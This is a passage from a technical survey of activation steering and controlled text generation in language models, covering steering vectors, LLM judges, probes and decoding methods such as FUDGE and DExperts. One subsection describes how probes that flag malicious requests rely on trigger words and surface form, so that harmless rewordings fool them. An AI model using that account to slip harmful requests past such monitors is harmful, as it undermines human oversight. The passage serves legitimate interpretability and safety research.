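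The size of the steering vector relative to the normal variation between examples may be enough to explain the correlation. Adding the vector once moves an activation by $d'$ standard deviations along it, which is a small change when separation is low. Later layers then receive an activation similar to many they would receive without steering.

Bhattarai and Alhanai, like Braun, stress that their evidence is correlational. A model that represents a behaviour in a simple, consistent way may show both clear separation and good steering without either causing the other. Testing for a cause would require changing how clearly a model represents a behaviour, for example through training, while keeping everything else fixed.

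### Why did free text give a different answer?

Bas and Novak's correlation of −0.045 across 50 behaviours seems to contradict these results. One difference is that they did not divide the separation by the spread within each group. They also used Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which the undivided measure failed in Bhattarai and Alhanai's test, where the correlation was almost the same (−0.03).

This explanation is incomplete. The undivided measure in that test had a rank correlation of 0.49, while Bas and Novak's was −0.122. Bhattarai and Alhanai also pooled all layers, which makes raw distances hard to compare because activations generally grow from layer to layer. Bas and Novak used only layer 15, so they did not have that problem.

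The outcome measures also differ. Bas and Novak used the average trait score of the steered text without subtracting the score of unsteered text, so a behaviour that the model already shows can score high even if the vector has no effect. Steerability is a slope, so it does not include this starting level.

Free text is also a more demanding test. In the multiple-choice studies, success means changing the logits of two tokens right after a question like those used to build the vector. In free text, the same vector must work at every position in a long answer, and a judge rates how well the answer shows the trait. A vector that passes the multiple-choice test could still fail in free text because it ruins the text. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not measure fluency.

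Even success on multiple-choice questions can depend heavily on the prompt. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, a 2025 study of the Big Five personality traits, found that steering changed a model's forced choices between self-descriptions, but the effect disappeared when the prompt also included a description of a character. Both conditions used the same steering vectors, derived from the same activations, so no measure of separation between those activations could have predicted the change.

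The null result therefore does little to show that separation is useless, and the positive results are only weak evidence that it predicts free-text steering. A useful test would compute the SNR for one set of behaviours and score the same vectors on both multiple-choice questions and free text.

### The best separator is not the best steering vector

Separation may help to choose a behaviour, but maximising it is a poor way to choose a direction for that behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between the usual steering vector and one that separates the groups as well as possible:

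$$\mathbf{w}_\gamma \propto (\Sigma_W + \gamma I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\gamma$ is small, the formula gives most weight to directions in which each group varies little, so the groups are easy to tell apart along them. When $\gamma$ is large, it returns the mean difference $\mathbf{v}$.

The main tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models. Detection worked best when $\gamma$ was about equal to the average variance per dimension. Steering worked best when $\gamma$ was 10 to 316 times that variance, comparing results at equal disturbance to unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths. In 59 of 60 combinations of depth, model and attribute, the best directions for steering were at least as close to the mean difference as the best directions for detection.

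Very low separation does seem to be a warning sign that steering will fail. *IDEEA* (2026) steers individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. At many heads, a probe for the target concept is no better than guessing, and steering there degrades the model without producing the intended behaviour, so the method steers only the heads with the most accurate probes. But high probe accuracy is not enough for steering to work, since Billa's probe was accurate even at early layers where steering had no effect.

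### Token cues and activation separation together

No study seems to have measured both token cues and activation separation for the same attributes, but the multiple-choice results show that activation separation is not just token separability. The researchers randomised the answer letters, so "A" is about as common among answers that show a behaviour as among those that do not. A score table built from the letters would therefore contain almost nothing, as in the example of sycophantic replies about an essay. Activation separation still varies between these datasets and predicts how well steering works on them.

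Token cues and separability may be harder to tell apart in ordinary text. If the polite examples contain "thanks" and the others do not, the word itself changes the activations. A politeness vector could then have a high SNR largely because of token cues, and both measures would predict steering for the same reason.

Attributes on which the two measures differ would be the most informative. Sycophantic agreement has clear activation separation but no token cues, while the instruction to include "hooray" has a perfect cue but probably little activation separation. If steering vectors depend on activation separation, they should work on sycophantic agreement and fail on "hooray", while a fixed logit bias should do the opposite. Xu and colleagues have already found that steering vectors fail on "hooray". A full test would need many such attributes, both measures taken from the same texts, and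 steering vectors of equal length.

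## Are strongly marked attributes easier to detect, and has the meaning changed or only the words?

Strongly marked attributes are easier to detect because one telltale word can be enough to identify them, even in a short text. But a detector that relies on such words will also detect the attribute in text where steering has changed little besides the words. Most success rates in steering research come from judges, and some come from probes, so what those rates mean depends on what these detectors respond to.

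### Detection adds up evidence

Suppose a token is 20 times as frequent in text with an attribute as in text without it. If both kinds of text were equally likely to begin with, one occurrence raises the probability of the attribute from 50% to about 95%. For a whole text $x$, and again treating its tokens as independent, the evidence adds up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{with}\mid x)}{P(\text{without}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{with})}{P(\text{without})} + \sum_i w(x_i)$$

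Here $w(x_i)$ is the $i$th token's weight, the same log ratio of frequencies as before. The strong token has a weight of log 20, or 3.0. A token that is 1.03 times as frequent has a weight of 0.03, so about 100 such tokens together match the strong one.

Real text needs to be much longer than that, because some of its weak cues count against the attribute even when the attribute is present. Suppose every token is either 1.03 times as frequent with the attribute or 1.03 times as frequent without it. Text with the attribute then contains about 50.7% of the first kind and 49.3% of the second, and their weights nearly cancel. On average, the sum reaches 3.0 only after about 7,000 tokens.

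A strong cue helps detection mainly in texts that contain it. If "thanks" appears in 20% of polite requests and 1% of others, its presence multiplies the odds of politeness by 20, but its absence multiplies them by only 0.81. A detector built on "thanks" would miss most polite requests that people write. It would do much better on requests steered by a bias toward "thanks", because the bias adds the word. The sum of the weights is also what an ideal logit bias raises, so it's no surprise that the classes An and Han found easy to induce were also easy to recognise.

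People can sometimes detect an attribute easily even when its cues are weak. *MATE* (2025) compared word lists with the labels that two people gave to 200 model responses. For formulaic transitions, the list's results matched the people's labels almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). For formality, the kappa was only 0.36, although the two people agreed well with each other (0.87). They must have used evidence that the list lacked, possibly including grammar and many weak cues.

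When an attribute depends on context, even a good reader may lack the evidence to detect it. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested a judge on 135 remarks about other people's performances, such as recitals. The judge recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of the 14 indirect ones. The labellers knew what each speaker privately thought, so they counted "It was interesting" as indirect criticism if the speaker had rated the performance 0 out of 3, but the judge saw only the remark. On 43 rewritten messages whose labels didn't depend on such knowledge, the judge agreed with the researchers 91% of the time.

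### What a judge counts as success

An and Han's politeness judge correctly labelled a much larger share of neutral requests than of polite ones when tested on real requests. Yet its reported accuracy is higher for Polite (84.5%) than for Neutral (72%). Like SWAI's higher figures, these accuracies also count every text correctly left out of a class, so a judge that never used the label Polite would still score 75.5% for it. The table shows the counts derived from the published rates.

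| | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine requests | 49 | 108 | 43 |
| Correctly recognised | 29 | 93 | 22 |
| Wrongly given this label | 11 | 41 | 4 |
| Reported accuracy | 84.5% | 72.0% | 87.5% |

The judge never confused polite requests with impolite ones. All 56 errors involved the Neutral label, usually because the judge labeled a request Neutral when people had found it polite or impolite.

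Its instructions probably explain this. They reserve Polite for explicit courtesy, such as gratitude, an apology or deferential wording. Hedging or indirectness alone is not enough, and everything else is Neutral. DLM-SWAI's measured success is therefore partly circular, because it promotes words such as "thanks" and "please" and so adds much of what the instructions count as polite. A method that made requests more considerate without stock phrases would get little credit, even if the people receiving them noticed the difference.

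Steering may produce requests that are more obviously polite than the ones people write. Averaged over the three classes, the judge recognised 65.5% of the genuine requests and 64.7% of those steered on LLaDA-8B. If Polite was the class it recognised best among the steered requests, it must have recognised at least the average, 64.7%, of the steered polite requests, compared with 59% of the genuine ones.

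Circularity cannot explain all the results, since Neutral was the hardest class to induce even though it is the judge's default. Requiring explicit courtesy is also reasonable. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts agreed with a model about "thank you" and "please", but found that it often gave too much weight to hedges such as "maybe" and "could you". An and Han's rule helps prevent that mistake, but it misses less explicit forms of politeness.

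The reading-level judge has its own biases. Its instructions list repetition and simple connectors such as "so" and "because" as signs of Elementary text, and transitions such as "nonetheless" as signs of Advanced text. The judge needs only two strong signs to label text Elementary, but three to label it Advanced. Over-steering also causes repetition, so the judge could label some corrupted text Elementary. The instructions warn against equating corruption with a low level, but the rule to choose the lower level when in doubt also applies to corrupted text.

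Other judges consider only whether an attribute is present. The concept judge in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) is told to ignore grammar, fluency and logical coherence. Used alone, a judge that checks only for the attribute can give incoherent text a high rating. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B toward corrigibility, a willingness to accept changes to itself, and asked whether the model would mind being given a new writing style. At high strength the answer broke down into repetitions of "What's gonna make it even better?", but the judge still rated it corrigible. The paper therefore also filters texts by fluency.

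Asking the judge a more demanding question can expose this kind of failure. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered models toward using analogies, for which "imagine" is a token cue because it often introduces them. At high steering strength, Gemma used "imagine" 37 to 40 times, but quality scores fell to between 1.0 and 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge had to look for a clear and developed analogy, and repeating "imagine" doesn't produce one.

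### What human raters and second judges can fix

Human raters can check whether a judge applies its instructions correctly, but if they work from the same instructions, they cannot check whether those instructions describe the attribute well. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a human annotator followed the judge's exact protocol and definitions, and the judge agreed with the annotator's labels 94% of the time. If a definition were too broad, both would probably make the same mistake.

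Instructions can also direct annotators' attention to the cues. An and Han asked their annotators to ignore corruption and repetition, and suggested that vocabulary might help them identify the reading level. The bias changes vocabulary most directly. The annotators' success in identifying Elementary text therefore shows that the wording had changed noticeably, but it is weaker evidence that a learner would find the text easier to follow.

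*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) told its raters to ignore whether a concept belonged in the text, because they otherwise marked down the out-of-place mentions that steering is meant to produce. This makes sense when measuring whether steering added a concept, but someone who wants to use the text also needs to know when raters find a mention out of place.

A second language model can catch errors that only the first one makes, but if it follows the same instructions, it misses whatever those instructions leave out. Some attributes are also hard for everyone to judge. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that models were generally reliable where experts were, and that experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviours. Judges may therefore agree most about strongly marked attributes, where they are also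 most likely to rely on the same cues.

One remedy is to avoid telling raters which words are cues, as *MATE* did by withholding its word lists from annotators. Another would be to delete the strongest cues from both steered and genuine texts and have the judge rate them again. If the share judged to have the attribute fell much more for the steered texts than for the genuine ones, steering probably changed little besides those words.

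### Probes can learn trigger words

Probes can depend on particular words too, because activations carry information about them. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes that flag malicious requests to language models. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new requests from the collections used for training. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually right more than 95% of the time.

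To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the malicious requests harmless without changing their form. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then paraphrased the harmless versions to change the form as well. The table shows how often the probes were right on requests from AdvBench, a collection of malicious requests.

| Model | Malicious requests | Harmless, same form | Harmless, paraphrased |
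|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the harmless requests that kept the form of malicious ones, so they had learned that form. They also relied on trigger words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

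The harmful and harmless training requests came from different collections and differed in form, so a probe could separate them without detecting harm. Paraphrasing may also have contributed to the result by making the requests look more like the harmless training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the training examples were poorly contrasted than that the models' activations lack information about harm.

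Probes can learn more from better-matched examples. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect three things about a request to an AI assistant: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. Half of the training requests came in groups of eight that covered every combination of the three within the same scenario, so the topic was of little help in predicting them.

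They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The answer is already in the request, although the title suggests a need to check live inventory. The table shows how often each method got all three properties right.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
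| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

Probes on the other three models gave similar results. They beat the word-count classifier by 20 to 24 points on the misleading requests, so they evidently used information beyond word counts. But each probe scored at least 30 points lower on these requests than on ordinary ones, so misleading words still had a strong effect.

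A probe can also find information in a model that the model fails to report when used as a judge. When Choo and colleagues gave Llama four examples and asked it to classify the ordinary requests itself, it got all three properties right only 68% of the time. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on 1,600 examples.

Measuring steering with a probe creates another risk of circularity. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered models toward mathematical concepts and then measured the steered text with the same concept vectors. These measurements changed much more than the text did. On prompts unrelated to the concepts, one model used a concept's name at most once per 10,000 words, with or without steering.

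### Holding the words fixed while the meaning changes

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked when four properties became detectable during the early training of OLMo 2 1B. The examples came in pairs that differed in a word or two, or in word order and grammar. The table compares the accuracy of word counts with that of probes.

| Property | Word counts | Training step at which probes reached 70% | Probes at step 36,000 |
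|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words ("betrayed" / "greeted") | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment ("excellent" / "terrible") | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Correct grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The better word counts identified a property, the earlier the probes could detect it. Four properties are too few to establish a rule, but the result supports the idea that strong token cues also make a property easier to detect in activations.

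The pairs for moral meaning kept the action the same. In one, a woman lies to her parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" her younger brother. To check whether the probe had merely memorised such words, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three kinds of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of their contrasting words. The probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for a classifier based on word counts.

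The probe had therefore not memorised particular words, but it could still have relied on how pleasant the words were. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are more pleasant than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" in almost any sentence. A classifier that used the meanings of individual words without their context would be a better comparison than one that used word counts.

Changing only a number avoids most of this problem. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, derived vectors for 171 emotions from stories written by the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then varied the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and measured the activations just before the model's reply. According to a summary by Anthropic, which develops Claude, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active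 as the dose rose to life-threatening levels. No emotional word changed, so the vectors must respond to something about the situation.

The same kind of vector can still respond to irrelevant tokens. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that 51.5% of emotion vectors' strongest responses to ordinary text fell on tokens with no conceptual content. The figure for random directions was 66.0%, so the emotion vectors were more selective than chance.

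Shared words also distort comparisons between whole sentences. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) took a sentence, its paraphrase, and a third sentence that used similar words but meant something else, and tested whether the activations of the first two were closest together. Failures became less common in later layers but never disappeared. Even models trained to compare meanings struggled when descriptions differed only in a colour, a size or who did what to whom. A steering vector based on average activations could therefore pick up shared wording in any layer.

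### Does steering follow the answer label or the judgment?

Multiple-choice tests can separate a change in meaning from a change in words, because the same judgment can be given a different letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four models on NormBank, a collection of behaviours that people have judged taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built the steering vectors with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors.

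A vector that points from "taboo" to "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it acts on the judgment, but should still favour C if it acts on the letter. The table shows both effects, averaged over the models and the three pairs of judgments. An effect of 3 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer relative to the other by about 20.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the judgments |
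|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under every reassignment, steering followed the letters more than the judgments. When all three letters changed their meaning, steering pushed the models slightly toward the wrong judgment. Testing these vectors only with the original letters would have shown a large effect that could easily look like a change in the models' judgments.

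The vectors seem to encode a place in a sequence of labels, not just the letter C. When Gao and colleagues replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, the effect carried over to the corresponding label, but more weakly. It also followed the label more than the row where the label appeared.

Results differed between datasets. For each dataset, the table shows in how many of the five reassignments steering moved the models toward the intended judgment, and in how many it affected the labels more than the judgments.

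| Dataset | Task | Moved toward the judgment | Labels stronger than judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormBank | Taboo, normal or expected behaviour | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Bad, acceptable or good actions | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

These are averages over the four models. The results for Qwen2.5 7B favoured the judgment on MNLI, and also on NormBank once Gao and colleagues varied the labels and the order of the rows. Results from a different method, which steers selected attention heads, also favoured the labels on NormBank in the three models where it worked.

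The contrast with Social Chemistry 101 may be due to the layer as much as the dataset. Gao and colleagues steered in middle layers for Social Chemistry 101, but about three quarters of the way through the models for NormBank and MNLI. On NormBank, steering at half depth slightly favoured the judgments, and the labels dominated only in later layers. Social Chemistry 101 also compares different actions, while the NormBank pairs keep the behaviour and setting the same and vary only the circumstances.

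The label effect came mostly from a small part of each vector. Gao and colleagues isolated the component that most directly changes the logits of the answer letters. It made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length and produced 96.3% of the label effect, while the remaining 84.6% produced 1.0%. Removing that component didn't make the vectors follow the judgment more, so the label effect wasn't masking a strong effect on judgments.

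This problem is more likely when the letters stay fixed while a vector is being built. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters when they built theirs, so the finding doesn't directly undermine the link between activation separation and steering in multiple-choice tests, but it does make those tests a doubtful guide to what a model will write. Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors for Llama 2 on open questions. Three judges scored the answers, and their scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 responses. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but didn't increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector made free text more sycophantic, although it didn't raise the multiple-choice score.

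### Artefacts in the contrast examples

A steering vector can also produce the right word with the wrong meaning. In one *AutoLexSteer* example, the goal is to make a model complete "The government moved public reserves to the" with "bank" instead of "treasury". Steering with the difference between the two words' input embeddings produced "bank of the river, away from the rising flood". A detector that checked only for the word "bank" would count this as a success.

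The paper's own method builds vectors from pairs of clue lists, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for a bank and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for a treasury. The shared clues keep the topic the same. Filters remove lists that reveal the answer and pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens, leaving only about a quarter of the pairs. With the resulting vector, the sentence ended "bank for safekeeping".

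The same paper tested whether vectors against sycophancy promoted honesty or just disagreement. Some prompts contained a dubious claim that the model should correct, and others contained a reasonable opinion, such as that regular exercise is good for the heart. GPT-4o scored from 0 to 2 how strongly each reply expressed the target behaviour, which for reasonable opinions meant needless disagreement.

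| Vector | Dubious claims | Reasonable opinions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| From multiple-choice questions | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| From clue lists | 1.54 | 0.30 |

Both vectors made the model correct more dubious claims, but also disagree more with reasonable opinions. The multiple-choice vector caused more of this disagreement, even though it led the model to correct fewer false claims, so part of its effect was probably a general tendency to disagree. Without the reasonable opinions, the test could not have distinguished that tendency from honesty.

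Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, and steered it with emotion vectors only while it read the descriptions of some of them. Steering with "blissful" made those activities more popular, on average by enough to turn an even choice into about a 77% preference. Steering with "hostile" reduced an even choice to about 15%. Claude answered with just a letter, and each pair appeared in both orders, so neither emotional words nor a preference for one letter can explain the result.

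## How can attributes without strong token cues be controlled?

Methods that adapt steering to the context or derive it from whole texts can control attributes without strong token cues. Diffuse attributes such as formality respond well to steering vectors averaged over complete answers. Context-dependent attributes such as sycophancy also respond to prompts and steering vectors, but a lower sycophancy rate may only mean that the model disagrees more often.

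### Predicting where a text is heading

A score table gives a token the same push everywhere. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, replaced the table with a classifier that reads the text so far. For each candidate token $v$, the classifier estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute $a$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(v \mid \text{beginning}, a) \;\propto\; P(v \mid \text{beginning})\; P(a \mid \text{beginning}, v)$$

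The first factor on the right comes from the language model and the second from the classifier. The classifier therefore adds $\log P(a \mid \text{beginning}, v)$ to the logit of each token $v$. This is the ideal bias that Cohen and colleagues derived, in the limit where the text must have the attribute. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut texts off at every point and gave each fragment the label of the complete text.

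Rhyme is a good test because no word rhymes by itself. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to rhyme with it, end a sentence and have ten syllables with every second one stressed. GPT-2 never met all three conditions, a fine-tuned version met them 21% of the time, and FUDGE met them 44% of the time. In one case, the line had to end with a rhyme for "fear". FUDGE could have produced "clear" after seven syllables, but it produced "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth. However, perplexity rose from 44 to 71. FUDGE's classifiers also relied on Yang and Klein supplying the required rhyme and the number of syllables left.

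FUDGE also works with much larger models. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) used it to keep Qwen2.5 72B's Japanese simple enough for learners. Six students held a six-turn conversation with each of four versions and marked what they did not understand.

| Method | Turns not understood | Words not understood | Naturalness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
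| Simple prompt | 60.6% | 17.2% | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt | 41.7% | 11.0% | 6.50 |
| Best of five drafts | 41.7% | 12.1% | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 16.7% | 8.0% | 7.33 |

With prompts alone, the model drifted back toward harder language as the conversation went on, while FUDGE kept the difficulty steady. But this result comes from only six students, and shorter replies may have contributed to it. In a separate automatic test, FUDGE's replies averaged 76 tokens, compared with 104 for the simple prompt.

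Beginner-level Japanese also has strong token cues. Students' understanding of a turn correlated strongly (0.78) with how many of its words they knew. A fixed penalty on advanced words might have worked too, but Jin and colleagues did not try one. Their study shows that FUDGE can beat prompting on a recent model, but the rhyme experiment is better evidence that FUDGE can control attributes without fixed cues.

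FUDGE is slow because the classifier has to evaluate every candidate token separately. Newer methods use a second language model as a token-level reward model, which scores the whole vocabulary at once. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the rule as

$$P'(v \mid \text{beginning}) \;\propto\; P(v \mid \text{beginning})\; \pi_r(v \mid \text{beginning})^{\lambda}$$

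where $\pi_r$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the token. *UniARM* (2026) develops the same approach for several goals at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A score table is the special case in which $\pi_r$ ignores the beginning of the text.

### Comparing two models or two prompts

Another way to obtain context-dependent scores is to compare two language models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, and added the difference between their logits to those of the original model:

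$$z'(v) = z(v) + \alpha\,\big(z^{+}(v) - z^{-}(v)\big)$$

Here $z^{+}$ comes from the non-toxic model, the "expert", and $z^{-}$ from the toxic one, the "anti-expert". All three models receive the same text, so the adjustment can change with every word. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the toxic model favours "her" over "his". Neither word is offensive, so a score table would have no basis for penalising "her".

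Without steering, 52% of ordinary prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. DExperts lowered this to 13%, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. Using the non-toxic model alone lowered the rate only to 46%, so most of the benefit came from contrasting it with the toxic model. About 650 toxic comments were enough for DExperts to match the best earlier method.

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *PromptCD*, which needs no extra models. The method runs one model with two opposed prompts, such as "answer from the context" and "answer from your own knowledge", and uses the contrast between the resulting logits. They found that a prompt often moves the logits in the right direction but not far enough to change the answer. In one test, the context stated that France's official language is English. Together with an instruction to rely on the context, this raised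 the logit of "English" by 4.9 and lowered that of "French" by 1.7, but "French" stayed ahead by about 0.5. Amplifying both changes by 8% would have put "English" ahead.

Bi and colleagues report consistent improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. However, the contrast carries over every difference between the two prompts, including accidental effects of their wording. It also can't help if the model responds to both prompts the same way. Such methods also need the model's logits, which many commercial services do not provide, a limit that *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) points out for FUDGE and DExperts.

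### Finding better directions in the activations

Some apparent failures of activation steering come from how researchers extract the steering vector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) tested 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B, consisting of fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and places that someone might love. The training prompts asked for the model's thoughts on general statements, and half the prompts began with an instruction, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.

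Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, and an earlier method always recorded the activations at the third. Steering toward fears succeeded 10% of the time with activations from that token and 75% with activations from the first, but using the first token lowered success on moods from 99% to 73%. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore chose the token separately at each layer, picking the one with the most attention to the added instruction.

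They also changed the labels. An instruction to act as someone afraid of snakes affects an answer about one's greatest fear much more than an answer about the colour of the sky, but the usual label is 1 for both prompts. The new label is the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction, so prompts on which the instruction has little influence count for less. The table gives success rates in percent.

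| Concepts | Third token, fixed | Token chosen by attention | With attention-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3 | 72.7 | 91.5 |
| Loved places | 20.0 | 77.9 | 95.6 |
| Personas | 62.5 | 62.7 | 93.6 |
| Expertise | 54.7 | 78.6 | 96.5 |
| Moods | 99.0 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Average | 49.3 | 78.2 | 94.8 |

These rates are optimistic because a question counted as a success if any of up to ten steering strengths worked, and someone who has to choose one strength would do worse. GPT-4o judged the answers to five questions per concept, and the study reports no separate score for coherence. The extra strengths do not explain the gain from the new labels, because the old labels averaged 78% with the same range. On Llama 3.1 70B, however, the new labels lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5%, and Davarmanesh and colleagues had to triple the training data before the new labels did slightly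 better than the old ones.

Many of these concepts also have obvious token cues. Steering toward a fear of mushrooms produced an answer about dreaming of a mushroom, and steering toward a love of Copenhagen produced one about wanting to learn Danish. The study shows that a concept can look unsteerable merely because the steering vector is poor, but not that steering works equally well for concepts without such cues.

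Formality and conceptual complexity are better tests of diffuse attributes. For these, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, first fine-tune two copies of a model on contrasting styles, such as formal and informal text. An additional training objective makes the activations for texts of the same style more alike and those for different styles less alike. They then run the same text $d$ through a fine-tuned copy and the original model:

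$$\Delta(d) = f(M_{\text{formal}}, d) - f(M_{\text{base}}, d)$$

The function $f$ averages a layer's activations over all the tokens of an answer. Both models process the same text, so most of the effect of its content should cancel out in the difference between their activations. The method reverses the sign of the differences from the informal copy, reduces all the differences to their eight main directions of variation, and takes a median, which is less sensitive to outliers than an average. Steering adds the resulting vector to the original model, so it no longer needs the fine-tuned copies.

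GPT-4.1 rated how difficult or formal the steered answers were from 1 to 10. The table gives the ratings for Qwen2.5 7B when steered toward each end.

| Vector | Complex | Simple | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 5.37 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Mean difference, all tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 | 6.83 | 2.30 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 | 8.61 | 2.22 |

Averaging over all tokens accounts for most of the improvement in controlling complexity. When Wang and colleagues used only the last token in their method, the "complex" answers scored 4.26 and the "simple" ones 4.73, so the method no longer controlled complexity. This makes sense for a diffuse attribute, since each token carries a little of the signal and averaging combines it, whereas averaging dilutes a single marker such as "hooray". The answers were also about 500 tokens long, which lets many weak cues add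 up.

The vectors had side effects. Qwen's answers scored 8.59 for scientific accuracy when steered toward complexity but 6.85 when steered toward simplicity. Llama 3.1 8B's answers scored only 4.06 when steered toward simplicity. Steering toward complexity also made the text more formal. The two attributes often occur together in ordinary writing, so a vector for one may always contain some of the other.

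### How much do nonlinear methods add?

The success rates of Davarmanesh and colleagues come from a nonlinear learner, the recursive feature machine. It trains a nonlinear function $f$ to predict the label from the activations $h$, and then asks which changes in the activations affect the prediction most:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

The gradient $\nabla f(h_i)$ points in the direction that raises the prediction fastest for example $i$. The learner repeatedly retrains $f$, giving more weight to the influential directions. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of $G$, which is the direction in which $f$ is most sensitive across all examples.

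Although the method learns its vector nonlinearly, it still adds that same vector in every context. With ordinary labels and tokens chosen by attention, the nonlinear learner reached 78.2% and a plain difference of means reached 74.4%. Choosing better tokens had raised the difference of means by 32 points, so the choice of token mattered far more than the choice between these two methods. Linear regression reached 50.8% with ordinary labels, but attention-based labels raised it to 83.5% and narrowed the nonlinear learner's lead over it from 27 points to 11.

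Fully nonlinear steering would recompute the gradient in each context and push along it. PPLM (2020) does roughly this with an attribute classifier. It left the toxicity rate at 52% in tests by Liu and colleagues, and it completed no couplets correctly in tests by Yang and Klein. Its classifiers for rhyme and stress were very poor, so its failure on couplets is weak evidence about what better classifiers could achieve. The top of the model may not contain the relevant information in an accessible form, so the choice of layer probably matters too.

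### Scoring whole texts

Sometimes an attribute becomes clear only once the text is complete. The simplest solution is to generate several drafts and have a judge pick the best, as Jin and colleagues did in a test with five drafts. The judge can consider the prompt, the facts and the entire reply, and doesn't have to score individual tokens.

Reranking works only if at least one draft has the attribute. If each draft has a 2% chance of having it, a set of five will include one that does about 10% of the time, and it takes 35 drafts to raise that chance to 50%. Reranking therefore suits attributes that already appear fairly often in the model's text.

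Training can make texts with such an attribute more common. The exponential tilt describes the ideal distribution over whole texts, but not how to write them one token at a time. Khalifa and colleagues sampled texts to find the right tilt, then trained a copy of the model to imitate the tilted distribution. They weighted each sampled text by its probability under that distribution divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The method can also combine requirements, for example that every text be about sports and half of them mention a woman. Strictly speaking, this training is not steering, because it changes the model's parameters.

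Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, likewise set targets for many answers taken together. They might want half of the nurses in a model's answers to be men, for example. They trained models to begin each answer with a control token that stands for one value of the attribute. One part of the training objective compares the target shares $P^*$ with the model's probabilities for these control tokens:

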